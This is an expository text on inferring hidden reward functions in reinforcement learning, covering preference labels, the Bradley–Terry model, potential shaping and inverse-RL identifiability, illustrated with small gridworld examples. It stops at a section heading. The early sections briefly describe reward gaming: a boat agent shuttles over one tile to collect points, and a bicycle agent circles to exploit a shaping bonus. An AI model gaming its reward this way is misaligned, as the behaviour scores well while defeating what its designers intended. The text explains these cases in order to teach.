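# Reward identification from unlabelled trajectories in reinforcement learning

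## Hidden rewards, unlabelled trajectories and preference labels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number attached to each step the agent takes, and the rule that assigns these numbers, called the reward function, defines the task. An engineer usually writes this function in advance. Reward identification deals with cases where nobody has written one, and where the available data are recordings of an agent acting in its environment, with no rewards recorded. There may also be a person willing to compare a few recordings and say which went better. The aim is to infer the reward function from this information, or at least enough of it to choose good actions.

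### A world of six cells

Researchers describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. For example, suppose a robot moves on a floor of six cells, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left, its goal is the bottom right cell, and the cell between them holds a hot plate. The cells are the states, and the actions are the four moves up, down, left and right. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The transition function P(s'|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. Every move works on this floor, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1. By contrast, the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) present a classic grid in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction.

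The reward is −0.5 for every step, a further −2 for stepping onto the hot plate and a further +5 for reaching the goal. "Markov" means that transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after ten steps, a limit called the horizon. Many papers set no horizon and instead multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built similar but larger grids in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with +50 for the goal, −1 per step and, in one of them, a lake of lava.

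A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent visits and actions it takes, and a segment is part of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, discounted if the setting uses a discount factor. The examples below use three trajectories on the six-cell floor.

| Trajectory | Steps | Times on the hot plate | Times at the goal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour through the top row | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
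| Straight across the hot plate | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten bumps against the left wall | 10 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected return of the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. Here the optimal policy takes the detour. An unlabelled trajectory lists only cells and moves, with no rewards, returns, ratings or comparisons.

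### Why the reward is hidden and labels are scarce

The reward for a world of six cells can be written in one sentence. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is far from clear what reward to write for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Engineers can add sensors, and Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) list examples in *PEBBLE*, including accelerometers to detect an opening door and thermal cameras to detect pouring. They note that even after such expense, an agent may find an unintended way to get a high return.

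The boat race of Leike and colleagues is a small example of this. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. This is meant to make it do laps, but it can earn the same points by shuttling back and forth over one tile. To measure the gap between the points earned and what the designer wanted, Leike and colleagues gave each grid a second function that captures the designer's intent and is hidden from the agent. This second function is the hidden reward, which defines the task but is never directly observed by the learner. Outside a test suite, it exists only implicitly, in the wishes of the people who set the task.

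The obvious remedy is to have a person supply the reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues called this prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They asked for comparisons between clips of one or two seconds. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over an average answer, so the 700 answers that went into a typical simulated robotics task came to somewhere between 35 minutes and an hour of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. That was 2017, and the asymmetry has outlasted the methods. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, still start from a large unlabelled collection and a small, expensive set of human answers, and warn that reward models overfit when the answers are few. A simulator can produce trajectories day and night. (A physical robot that can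 break while it explores is another matter, so trajectories are often cheap rather than always.)

### Preference labels and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference label is a person's answer to the question of which of two trajectories, or two segments, is better. To get from such answers back to a reward, a learner needs an assumption about how people produce them. Almost everyone in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write G(τ) for the return of trajectory τ. Then the probability that a person prefers τ¹ to τ² is

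P(τ¹ ≻ τ²) = exp G(τ¹) / (exp G(τ¹) + exp G(τ²)) = σ(G(τ¹) − G(τ²)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. On the six-cell floor the detour has return 3 and the straight route 2, a difference of 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73. A person who follows the model therefore picks the detour about 73 times in a hundred. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

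The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, conclude that pairwise answers can never fix the absolute level of what people compare, since adding 10 to both returns leaves every probability unchanged. Noise in the answers is useful because we can infer from the 73% how much better the detour is, whereas a person who always named the better trajectory would reveal only the order.

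The model is an idealisation, and its unit of reward is partly a convention. Yang and colleagues divide the returns by a temperature, which is larger for more erratic raters, so halving both the temperature and all the rewards has no observable effect. The model also predicts that errors vanish as the gap between two trajectories' returns grows. Real people make mistakes at some constant rate however large the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. Finally, the model rules out circular preferences: if raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) calls this property strong stochastic transitivity.

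### Linear rewards and the feature vector of a policy

A reward function on a large state space has too many values to estimate one by one from a few hundred labels. Most of the theory therefore assumes that the reward is linear in known features:

r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a).

Here φ(s,a) is a list of d numbers that the learner can compute for any state and action, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. For the robot, φ can have three entries: a 1 for every step, a 1 if the move leads onto the hot plate, and a 1 if it leads to the goal. The hidden weights are then θ = (−0.5, −2, 5). The assumption allows any reward on a finite state space if φ has a separate feature for every pair of state and action, but d then equals the number of pairs.

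Adding up the features along a trajectory gives a vector φ(τ), and the return is θ·φ(τ). The detour has φ(τ) = (4, 0, 1), the three counts in the table above, so its return is θ·φ(τ) = −2 + 0 + 5 = 3. The feature vector of a policy, φ(π), is the expected value of φ(τ) over the trajectories the policy produces, with discounting where the setting uses it. A policy that takes the detour or the straight route with probability 1/2 each has φ(π) = (3, 0.5, 1) and value −1.5 − 1 + 5 = 2.5.

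The value of any policy is therefore θ·φ(π), which splits the problem into estimating φ(π) and estimating θ. The vector φ(π) depends only on the environment and the policy, so an agent can estimate it without knowing the task. The weights θ depend on what people want. Under the Bradley–Terry model, estimating θ from preference labels is logistic regression, with the difference φ(τ¹) − φ(τ²) as the input and the person's answer as the output.

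### What "identified up to" means

Suppose the learner has two trajectories, the detour and the straight route, and unlimited answers about which is preferred. It can estimate the 73% preference rate to any precision, and so learn that the difference in return is 1. The difference in features is (4, 0, 1) − (2, 1, 1) = (2, −1, 0), so the learner knows that 2θ₁ − θ₂ = 1. Both the true weights and the weights (0, −1, −5) satisfy this equation, but the latter put no penalty on steps and penalise reaching the goal. Under them the detour returns −5 and the straight route −6, again a difference of 1. More answers about the same pair cannot distinguish the two sets of weights, and an agent that optimised the wrong set would spend its ten steps avoiding the goal.

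Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the unlimited data a learner would see if R were the true reward. Put two rewards R₁ and R₂ in the same group whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). The data can determine only which group contains the true reward. The data identify the reward up to a set of changes T when two rewards share a group exactly if some change in T turns one into the other. This means that no change in T affects the data, and every change outside T does.

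Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. If all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies, a learner who wants only an optimal policy in that environment can pick any of them. Skalse and colleagues state this as a test. Let f(R) be the data that reward R produces, and let g(R) be what one wants to compute from R, such as its set of optimal policies. The data suffice for computing g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Data from the single pair of routes fail this test badly.

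### Potential shaping

One family of changes passes it, and it will turn up again and again. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward by

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a way to give an agent hints without changing its task. The agent receives the potential of each state it enters and pays back the potential of each state it leaves. Along a trajectory of n steps the extra terms telescope:

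[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

With γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as the trajectory gets longer, so the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. The best policy therefore remains the best, and the difference in expected return between it and any near-optimal policy stays the same.

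A bonus for moving towards a goal needs a matching penalty for moving away. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but forgot to punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. When the bonus is defined as the change in a potential function, a closed loop without discounting earns a total bonus of exactly zero.

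Without discounting, the term Φ(sₙ) does not shrink, so the usual definition sets the potential to zero in terminal states. If the top middle cell of the robot's floor has a potential of 10 that does not drop to zero when the episode ends, the robot can walk there, push against the wall until its ten steps run out, and keep the 10. Its return is −5 + 10 = 5, which is more than the 3 for the detour. With a time limit, the state therefore has to include the elapsed time, and the potential has to be zero when time runs out.

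### Collect, ask, fit, optimise

The split between φ(π) and θ suggests an order of work. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in four steps, and their algorithm REGIME made the scheme provable:

1. Collect pairs of trajectories from the environment, without using any reward.
2. Show the pairs to people and obtain a preference label for each.
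3. Fit the reward to the labels, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights under which the observed answers are most probable.
4. Compute a policy that maximises the fitted reward.

People are needed only in the second step. They can work in parallel on a finished batch, without anyone waiting for a robot, and engineers can tune the other steps without raters. Because the first step uses no reward, the same trajectories can be used for many tasks. In the offline setting of Yang and colleagues, the first step is already done when learning begins. The learner receives a fixed collection of trajectories and is not allowed to act in the environment.

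In the older theoretical scheme, a person gives feedback after every round. In *Dueling RL* (2021), for example, the learner runs two policies, a person compares the two resulting trajectories, and the learner updates its estimates before starting again. These comparisons are its only source of information. Every round needs a label, including those that serve mostly to explore the environment. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues consider this impractical in real applications, and Zhan and colleagues object that people must wait while the agent gathers new trajectories.

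An agent that optimises a fitted reward will reach behaviour that nobody has judged, and collecting labels during training lets a person correct it there. This was one of the reasons Christiano and colleagues collected labels that way. PEBBLE is an intermediate case. Its agent first explores with no task reward, because clips of an untrained agent are nearly random and hard to judge, and then alternates between preference queries and training.

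Separating the steps also separates two data requirements. The trajectory count is the number of trajectories an algorithm must collect to reach a given accuracy, and the label count is the number of preference labels it needs to do so. The usual target is an ε-optimal policy, whose expected return is within ε of the best achievable.

This raises two questions. The first is which rewards even unlimited unlabelled trajectories cannot distinguish, and how far unlimited preference labels would separate those rewards. The second is how to gather data that determine the reward well enough when it is not yet clear which distinctions the learner will need to make. The learner also cannot write down the trajectories for a preference query directly; it has to find policies that produce them.

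In the robot example, the number of labels the learner needs depends heavily on which trajectories it compares. To learn the weight of the goal, it might compare the detour with the ten bumps against the wall. Their returns differ by 8, so a person following the Bradley–Terry model would choose the bumps about once in 3,000 answers, and the learner would need thousands of labels to distinguish a difference of 8 from one of 9. Comparing the bumps with a trajectory that dawdles and reaches the goal on the tenth step isolates the same weight with a difference of only 5, so the person would choose the bumps about once in 150 answers. But the learner can make this more informative comparison only if somebody has already recorded a dawdling trajectory. The coverage of the collected trajectories is how well they represent what any policy of interest could do. In the four-step scheme, the learner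 has to secure coverage before collecting any labels.

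## What trajectories reveal about the reward without any labels

Suppose the robot on the six-cell floor wanders at random for a million episodes, and a learner has to infer the task from the recordings. Many trajectories cross the hot plate and many end at the goal, but the learner can't determine which of these outcomes anybody wanted. More data or a better method would not help.

### Exploration that ignores the reward

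Let ρ(s₀) be the probability that an episode starts in state s₀, and let π(aₜ|hₜ) be the probability that the exploring agent takes action aₜ after the history hₜ, meaning all states and actions so far. The probability of a trajectory is a product of start, policy and transition terms:

P(τ) = ρ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|hₜ) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

The start and transition terms describe the environment. If the engineer chose the exploring policy without regard to the reward, the policy terms don't depend on the reward either. So P(τ|r₁) = P(τ|r₂) for any two candidate rewards r₁ and r₂, and Bayes' rule gives

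P(r₁|τ) / P(r₂|τ) = [P(τ|r₁) / P(τ|r₂)] × [P(r₁) / P(r₂)] = P(r₁) / P(r₂).

Each trajectory multiplies the prior odds between the candidate rewards by one, so the odds stay the same no matter how many trajectories are observed. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, f(R) is the same for every reward, so all rewards fall into a single group.

Because π may depend on the history, the proof also covers an agent that seeks out cells it has rarely visited. The proof does assume that the learner's beliefs about the reward are independent of its beliefs about the environment. A learner that thinks people build walls around dangerous places could infer danger from a wall, but it would be learning this from the floor plan, and the robot's choices would add nothing.

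The transition probabilities can be estimated from unlabelled trajectories. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) estimates P(s'|s,a) as the fraction of times that action a in state s led to s'. This estimate converges to the true probability if every state-action pair keeps recurring. The transition probabilities are enough to compute the feature vector of any policy, but not the weights θ.

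### Watching an agent that pursues the reward

Without labels, the reward can enter the product only through the policy terms. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore takes trajectories from an agent that already acts on the hidden reward and tries to infer the reward from the agent's choices. Cao and colleagues trace this problem back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from optimal control behaviour.

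Suppose first that the agent is optimal. Each action it takes must be at least as good as every alternative in that state, which gives a set of linear inequalities on the reward. A constant reward satisfies all of them because it makes every policy optimal. Skalse and colleagues exclude this trivial solution by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, so an agent with a constant reward would visibly try every action.

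They then prove that another reward r' fits the observed policy exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

r'(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a,

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. Here Ψ acts as the value function of the new reward. To construct a fitting reward, pick any Ψ, set the reward of each optimal action so that equality holds, and make the reward of every other action as much lower as you like. Potential shaping is a special case, but the freedom goes far beyond it, because the cost of every mistake is open. On the robot's floor, a penalty of 1.1, 2 or 2,000 for the hot plate produces the same detour.

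Trajectories reveal even less about the reward than the full policy does, because an optimal agent may never visit some of the states it could reach. The robot on its detour never stands on the hot plate, so its trajectories don't show what it would do there. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in such states can take almost any value, provided that entering them doesn't become attractive. For instance, the robot would still take the detour if we added 100 to the reward for stepping from the hot plate to the goal and subtracted 100 from the reward for stepping onto the hot plate.

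Every reward that fits the robot's behavior makes the detour the best route, so any of them would do for someone who only wants the robot to repeat the detour on this floor. Copying the robot would work equally well. Cao and colleagues want the reward because it can be used to predict what agents do when their environment changes. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change whenever economic policy does.

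### Why a noisy agent reveals more

If an agent sometimes makes mistakes, we can infer how much they reduce its return from how often it makes them, just as we can infer the size of a difference in return from the frequency of wrong answers under the Bradley–Terry model. Two models of such an agent are common.

Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V*(s) is the largest of these values in state s. The advantage, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), is zero for optimal actions and negative for the others. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s,a)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. An entropy-regularised agent instead maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, which at each step is λ times the entropy of its choice, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). The entropy-regularised agent accounts for its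 own future randomness when it plans, whereas the Boltzmann-rational agent plans as if all its later actions will be optimal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that either policy determines a reward of the form r(s,a) up to potential shaping. If the reward also depends on the next state, the policy reveals only the expected reward for each state and action, so reward can be shifted between possible next states as long as that expectation stays the same. Both agents try every action, so their trajectories eventually reveal the policy in every reachable state. Observing trajectories instead of the policy therefore loses only information about the rewards of transitions that can't occur. For example, a noisy robot sometimes crosses the hot plate, and how often it does so depends on the penalty.

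### The reward formula and its free function

For the entropy-regularised agent the whole set of compatible rewards has a closed form. Let V(s) be the best achievable value from state s, entropy bonus included, and let

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')].

Maximising Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a) plus the entropy bonus gives the policy π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Take logarithms, multiply by λ and insert the definition of Q:

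λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s).

Solving for the reward gives the formula of Cao and colleagues:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

The observer can estimate π and the transitions but not v, because any function v gives a reward that yields the observed π. If we substitute the formula's reward into the expression for the value and use v as the value of the next state, the two terms in γE[v(s')] cancel, leaving λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities sum to one, so this equals v(s). Thus v solves the value equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, and the corresponding policy is the observed π. Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping.

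With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n degrees of freedom, one value of v for each state. With six states and four actions, behaviour fixes 18 of the reward's 24 degrees of freedom.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that economists had the result earlier. In their dynamic discrete choice models, people maximise a payoff plus a random shock that the observer can't see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, people choose exactly as an entropy-regularised agent would. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the corresponding theorem in 2002.

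### Two states, three rewards, one policy

An agent is in one of two states, A or B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. It has λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and it picks B as its next state 80% of the time, whichever state it is in. With v = 0, the formula gives a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 for picking B and log 0.2 = −1.61 for picking A. Adding 1.61 to every reward doesn't affect behaviour and changes these to 1.39 and 0, which the table lists as the heading reward.

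Raising v(B) by c raises the two entries for actions taken in B by c and lowers the two entries for actions that lead to B by γc = c/2. With c = 2.77, this gives a reward for being in B, whatever the agent does there, while with c = 4 the reward is highest for leaving B.

| Reward | In A: stay | In A: move | In B: stay | In B: move | Picks B, γ = 0.5 | Picks B, γ = 0.9 | Picks B, γ = 0.5, half of moves fail |
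|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading (c = 0) | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Residence (c = 2.77) | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| Exit (c = 4) | 0 | −0.61 | 3.39 | 4 | 80% | 95% | 67% |

Under the exit reward, the agent stays in B four times out of five, even though leaving gives a higher immediate reward. The agent can collect the high rewards only while it is in B, so staying keeps them available. An observer who sees only the first column of percentages can't separate the effect of immediate reward from that of possible later reward.

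### A second discount factor or a second environment

The other two columns of percentages show how to separate them. If the same agent cares more about the future, with discount factor g in place of 0.5, its log-odds of picking B become

log 4 + (g − 0.5)c.

The observer measures the log-odds and solves for c. An agent that picks B 92% of the time at g = 0.9 must have c ≈ 2.77, which corresponds to the residence reward. The observer can also distinguish the rewards by changing the environment. If half of all attempted moves fail and leave the agent where it was, the preference for B weakens more under the exit reward than under the others.

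Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Two policies that come from the same reward, under different discount factors or transitions, identify the reward up to an additive constant if no non-constant potential in one setting produces the same change in reward as a non-constant potential in the other. With n states and k actions, a match would have to satisfy nk equations with only 2n unknown values, so the condition usually holds when actions have varied effects.

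The theorem assumes exact policies, and small errors in estimated ones can produce large errors in c. In the example, the observer divides by g − 0.5, so an error of 0.05 in the log-odds shifts c by about 0.13 at g = 0.9 but by 5 at g = 0.51, which is more than the distance between the heading reward and the exit reward. Cao and colleagues therefore identify the conditioning of the linear system as a key practical requirement. A new environment is also usually easier to arrange than an agent with the same reward and a different discount factor.

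### When one environment is enough

A deadline can replace the second discount factor. With a deadline, the potential of the final state still counts towards the return, so a reward with the wrong potential would make the agent favour particular final states. If the observer knows that the true reward is the same at every time step, the agent's behaviour near the deadline can show that the potential is wrong.

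*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) works out when the reward can be identified in deterministic environments. In such an environment, an entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 produces each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return). On the robot's floor, the agent would take the detour about 2.7 times as often as the straight route, because the detour's return is higher by 1. We can therefore infer differences in return from how often the agent takes each trajectory, much as we can from preference labels.

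The observer must solve a system of linear equations, one for each possible trajectory, to get the rewards of single actions from returns. Kim and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are state-action pairs and whose arrows show which pairs can follow which. If every node can be reached from every other, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant for long enough horizons exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. One action that leaves the state unchanged is enough to make such a graph aperiodic. For a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences, they therefore recommend a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

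If a piece on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step, the colour of its final square depends only on where it started and how many moves it made. A potential with one value on dark squares and another on light squares then adds the same amount to every trajectory with the same start and length, so behaviour can't reveal it. The robot avoids this problem because it can bump into walls, at least if the episode doesn't end at the goal.

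Random transitions can make the reward impossible to identify. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. If one state gives 10 more reward than the rest, the agent can't affect how often it gets there, so it acts at random, exactly as it would under a constant reward. Cao and colleagues later extended the positive result to environments with random transitions, provided the actions influence the future in sufficiently varied ways.

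One can also restrict the reward to depend only on the current state. According to Kang, such a reward is identified up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only potentials Φ for which Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')] doesn't depend on the action. The two-state world meets this condition because its actions lead to different states. Of all the rewards that fit the 80% policy, only the residence reward and its constant shifts depend on the state alone.

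Behaviour can partly test the assumption that the reward is state-only. In this world, a state-only reward must produce the same log-odds of picking B from either state, so we can rule it out if an agent picks B 80% of the time from A but only 60% from B. Behaviour that fits a state-only reward supports it less than it seems to, because the heading reward, which depends on the action, fits the 80% policy equally well.

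Economists usually rely on an anchor action, whose reward they assume is known in every state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, at a known price. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction. That is fair for behaviour in the observed environment, but the choice of anchor can affect predictions in other environments. For example, setting the reward for picking A to zero selects the heading reward in the table. If the residence reward is the true one, the observer will predict that the agent picks B 80% of the time, when it actually does so 92% of the time.

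### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs surprisingly few observations to infer the reward, even if the agent is perfectly optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers rewards that depend only on the state, and separates ambiguity that changing the environment can remove from ambiguity that no environment can remove. The permanent ambiguity consists of the reward's scale and zero point, and the possibility that the reward is constant and the agent only happens to act as if it preferred some states to others.

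Their procedure first finds the best and worst states through knockout tournaments. The experimenter builds an environment in which the agent, placed in one of two states, can either remain there forever or switch to the other, and its choice shows which state it prefers. A single environment can compare all the states in pairs at once. In each remaining state, the experimenter then lets the agent either stay put or take a transition that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent is indifferent determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can find this α for all the remaining states at once by binary search.

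This procedure takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments for d states and accuracy ε. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, it takes about 7 rounds to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 for the search. The gambles show how much the states' rewards differ as well as how they rank. Noise in the agent's behaviour provides the same information in the formula of Cao and colleagues. Two environments can therefore suffice for an entropy-regularised agent, because its mistakes already reveal the sizes of the differences.

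Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that an observer can change the environment arbitrarily. For a limited set of environments, they propose a greedy rule that always picks the environment guaranteeing the largest reduction in the set of compatible rewards. This rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. In their simulations, an experimenter placed walls in a grid of 100 cells, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the experimenter used a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and selection rule misestimated at least one cell's reward by more than 5.

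### Results since 2025

Recent work covers more general settings and finite data, but the basic ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends identification up to potential shaping beyond finite tables to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. The reward is also undetermined on sets of states and actions that the agent visits with probability zero.

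With finite data, the term λ log π(a|s) is hard to estimate for rare actions. An action that the agent takes once in a thousand visits has a log-probability of about −6.9, but an observer with a few hundred visits to that state may never see it. The simple frequency estimate is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error bounds for reconstructing the compatible reward that a least-squares criterion selects. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses among the compatible rewards by assuming that the true one is sparse or low-rank. Such assumptions can be sensible, but the choice between the heading and the residence reward then depends on the assumption rather than the trajectories.

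### Agents that are still learning

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its task and follows one fixed policy, but many recordings come from agents that are still learning. Before such an agent has received any reward, its actions can't depend on the reward, so by the proof at the start of this section they carry no information about it. Its actions start to carry information as it changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives.

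Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) used this change in *Learning from a Learner*. Their observer assumes that the policy improves over time and infers a reward that would explain the improvement. By optimising that reward further, the observer could outperform the agent it had watched, in tasks with both discrete and continuous states and actions.

How much an observer can infer about the reward depends on how precisely they know the learning rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the agent adjusts its policy parameters in the direction that raises its return fastest. If the reward is linear, the return is θ·φ(π), so this direction is linear in the unknown weights θ. Each observed adjustment therefore gives linear equations for θ, and the size of the steps fixes the scale of θ if the observer knows the learning rate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning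 from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learning rate is known and small, and that the observer sees all states and actions. Someone observing a person or somebody else's software will seldom know this much.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can learn about rewards under weaker assumptions. In its example, a recommendation system observes a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose the system knows only that the viewer has no regret, meaning that the viewer's average shortfall compared with always choosing the best option goes to zero. The system can then find the best option by copying the viewer's last choice, and its total loss is at most 1 more than the viewer's. But no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the sizes of the rewards, because for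 any method there is a no-regret learner on which its average error never shrinks. Once the viewer has settled on thrillers, their choices may not show whether they like comedies almost as much or far less.

The observer can recover the sizes of the rewards if the viewer's choices follow the Boltzmann rule with a known β and the viewer's reward estimates converge to the true values. The observer counts how often the viewer picks each option and inverts the rule, and the early errors average out. This gives every reward once the observer fixes their sum. With more than one state, the guarantee covers only the action values Q*, not the reward itself. Similarly, when an agent has finished learning, its optimal choices show which option is best, but noisy choices also show by how much if the observer knows the form of the noise.

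### What if the observer has the wrong model of the agent?

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. To use the formula of Cao and colleagues, the observer must know λ, γ and the transitions, but only the transitions can be inferred from the recordings. If the observer's λ is twice the true value, all inferred differences in reward double. This error is milder than others because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

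Cao and colleagues observe that many older algorithms tacitly treat the agent as short-sighted, with choice probabilities proportional to exp(r(s,a)). In the two-state world, such an algorithm returns the heading reward regardless of which reward in the table is true. An agent that always picks the worst action under r produces the same trajectories as one that always picks the best action under −r. An observer cannot distinguish the two from any number of recordings, and so can infer the sign of the reward only by assuming that the agent is trying to do well.

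Even the two standard models of a noisy agent imply different rewards for the same behaviour. Consider again the agent that picks B 80% of the time from A and 60% of the time from B, and set λ = β = 1. Treating it as entropy-regularised gives the reward log π(a|s), up to shaping. Treating it as Boltzmann-rational gives log π(a|s) minus the log-probability of the most likely action in that state, because the best action must have an advantage of zero. That adds 0.22 to every reward in A and 0.51 to every reward in B, so the two rewards differ by 0.29 per step in how much they favour B over A. By Kang's condition, no potential in this world can produce a difference that depends only on the state. So no reward is compatible with the behaviour under both models, although both fit it perfectly.

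Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so the models are often wrong in practice. How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. A good fit in one environment is no evidence that the model is right, because the formula produces a compatible reward for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, including the policy of an agent that has no goal.

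A second environment or discount factor does allow a test, because a single reward must then fit both policies. In the two-state world, under every reward that fits the original 80% policy, a more patient agent with γ = 0.9 would pick B equally often from A and from B. If it picks B 92% of the time from A and 85% from B, no single reward fits both policies, so the model of the agent or the assumption that the reward stayed the same must be false.

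## Inferring rewards from unrated reactions and from state sequences

Recordings of a robot acting at random can carry information about the reward, even though the robot's choices reveal nothing about its task, if they include the reactions of a person watching, such as a frown, a nod or a reach for the off switch. The learner still has to work out what these reactions mean, because nobody has said whether they are good or bad.

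### Reactions of unknown meaning

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, named this problem and gave it its standard form. In each round the learner sees a context x, takes one of K actions a and observes a reaction y. The context might be a spoken command, and the reaction a gesture, a click or a brain signal. The round also produces a reward r of 0 or 1, which the learner never sees. Each round is a trajectory of one step, and the value V(π) of a policy is the share of rounds in which it earns the reward.

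No method can infer rewards from every kind of reaction. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, consider a reaction that only repeats the context and the action. This reaction gives the learner no new information, so any assignment of rewards fits the recordings. A method therefore has to assume something about what the reaction depends on.

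In 2021, Xie and colleagues made the strictest assumption, that the reaction depends only on the reward and so is independent of both x and a given r. This rules out a second user who shows approval in a different way, and a reaction that reflects what the learner just did, such as a glance towards the lamp it has switched on.

Their algorithm uses the assumption as follows. A decoder ψ(y) turns each reaction into a guess at the reward, between 0 and 1. Let m₁ be the average guess when the reward is 1, and m₀ the average guess when it is 0. By assumption these averages are the same for every context and action, so the decoded value of a policy is V(π)m₁ + (1 − V(π))m₀. Subtracting the decoded value of a baseline policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, gives

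decoded value of π − decoded value of π₀ = (V(π) − V(π₀)) × (m₁ − m₀).

The learner can estimate the left side from the recordings, and it looks for the policy and decoder that maximize it. As long as m₁ exceeds m₀, a better policy gets a higher score, even if the decoder makes many mistakes.

### Why success and failure can trade places

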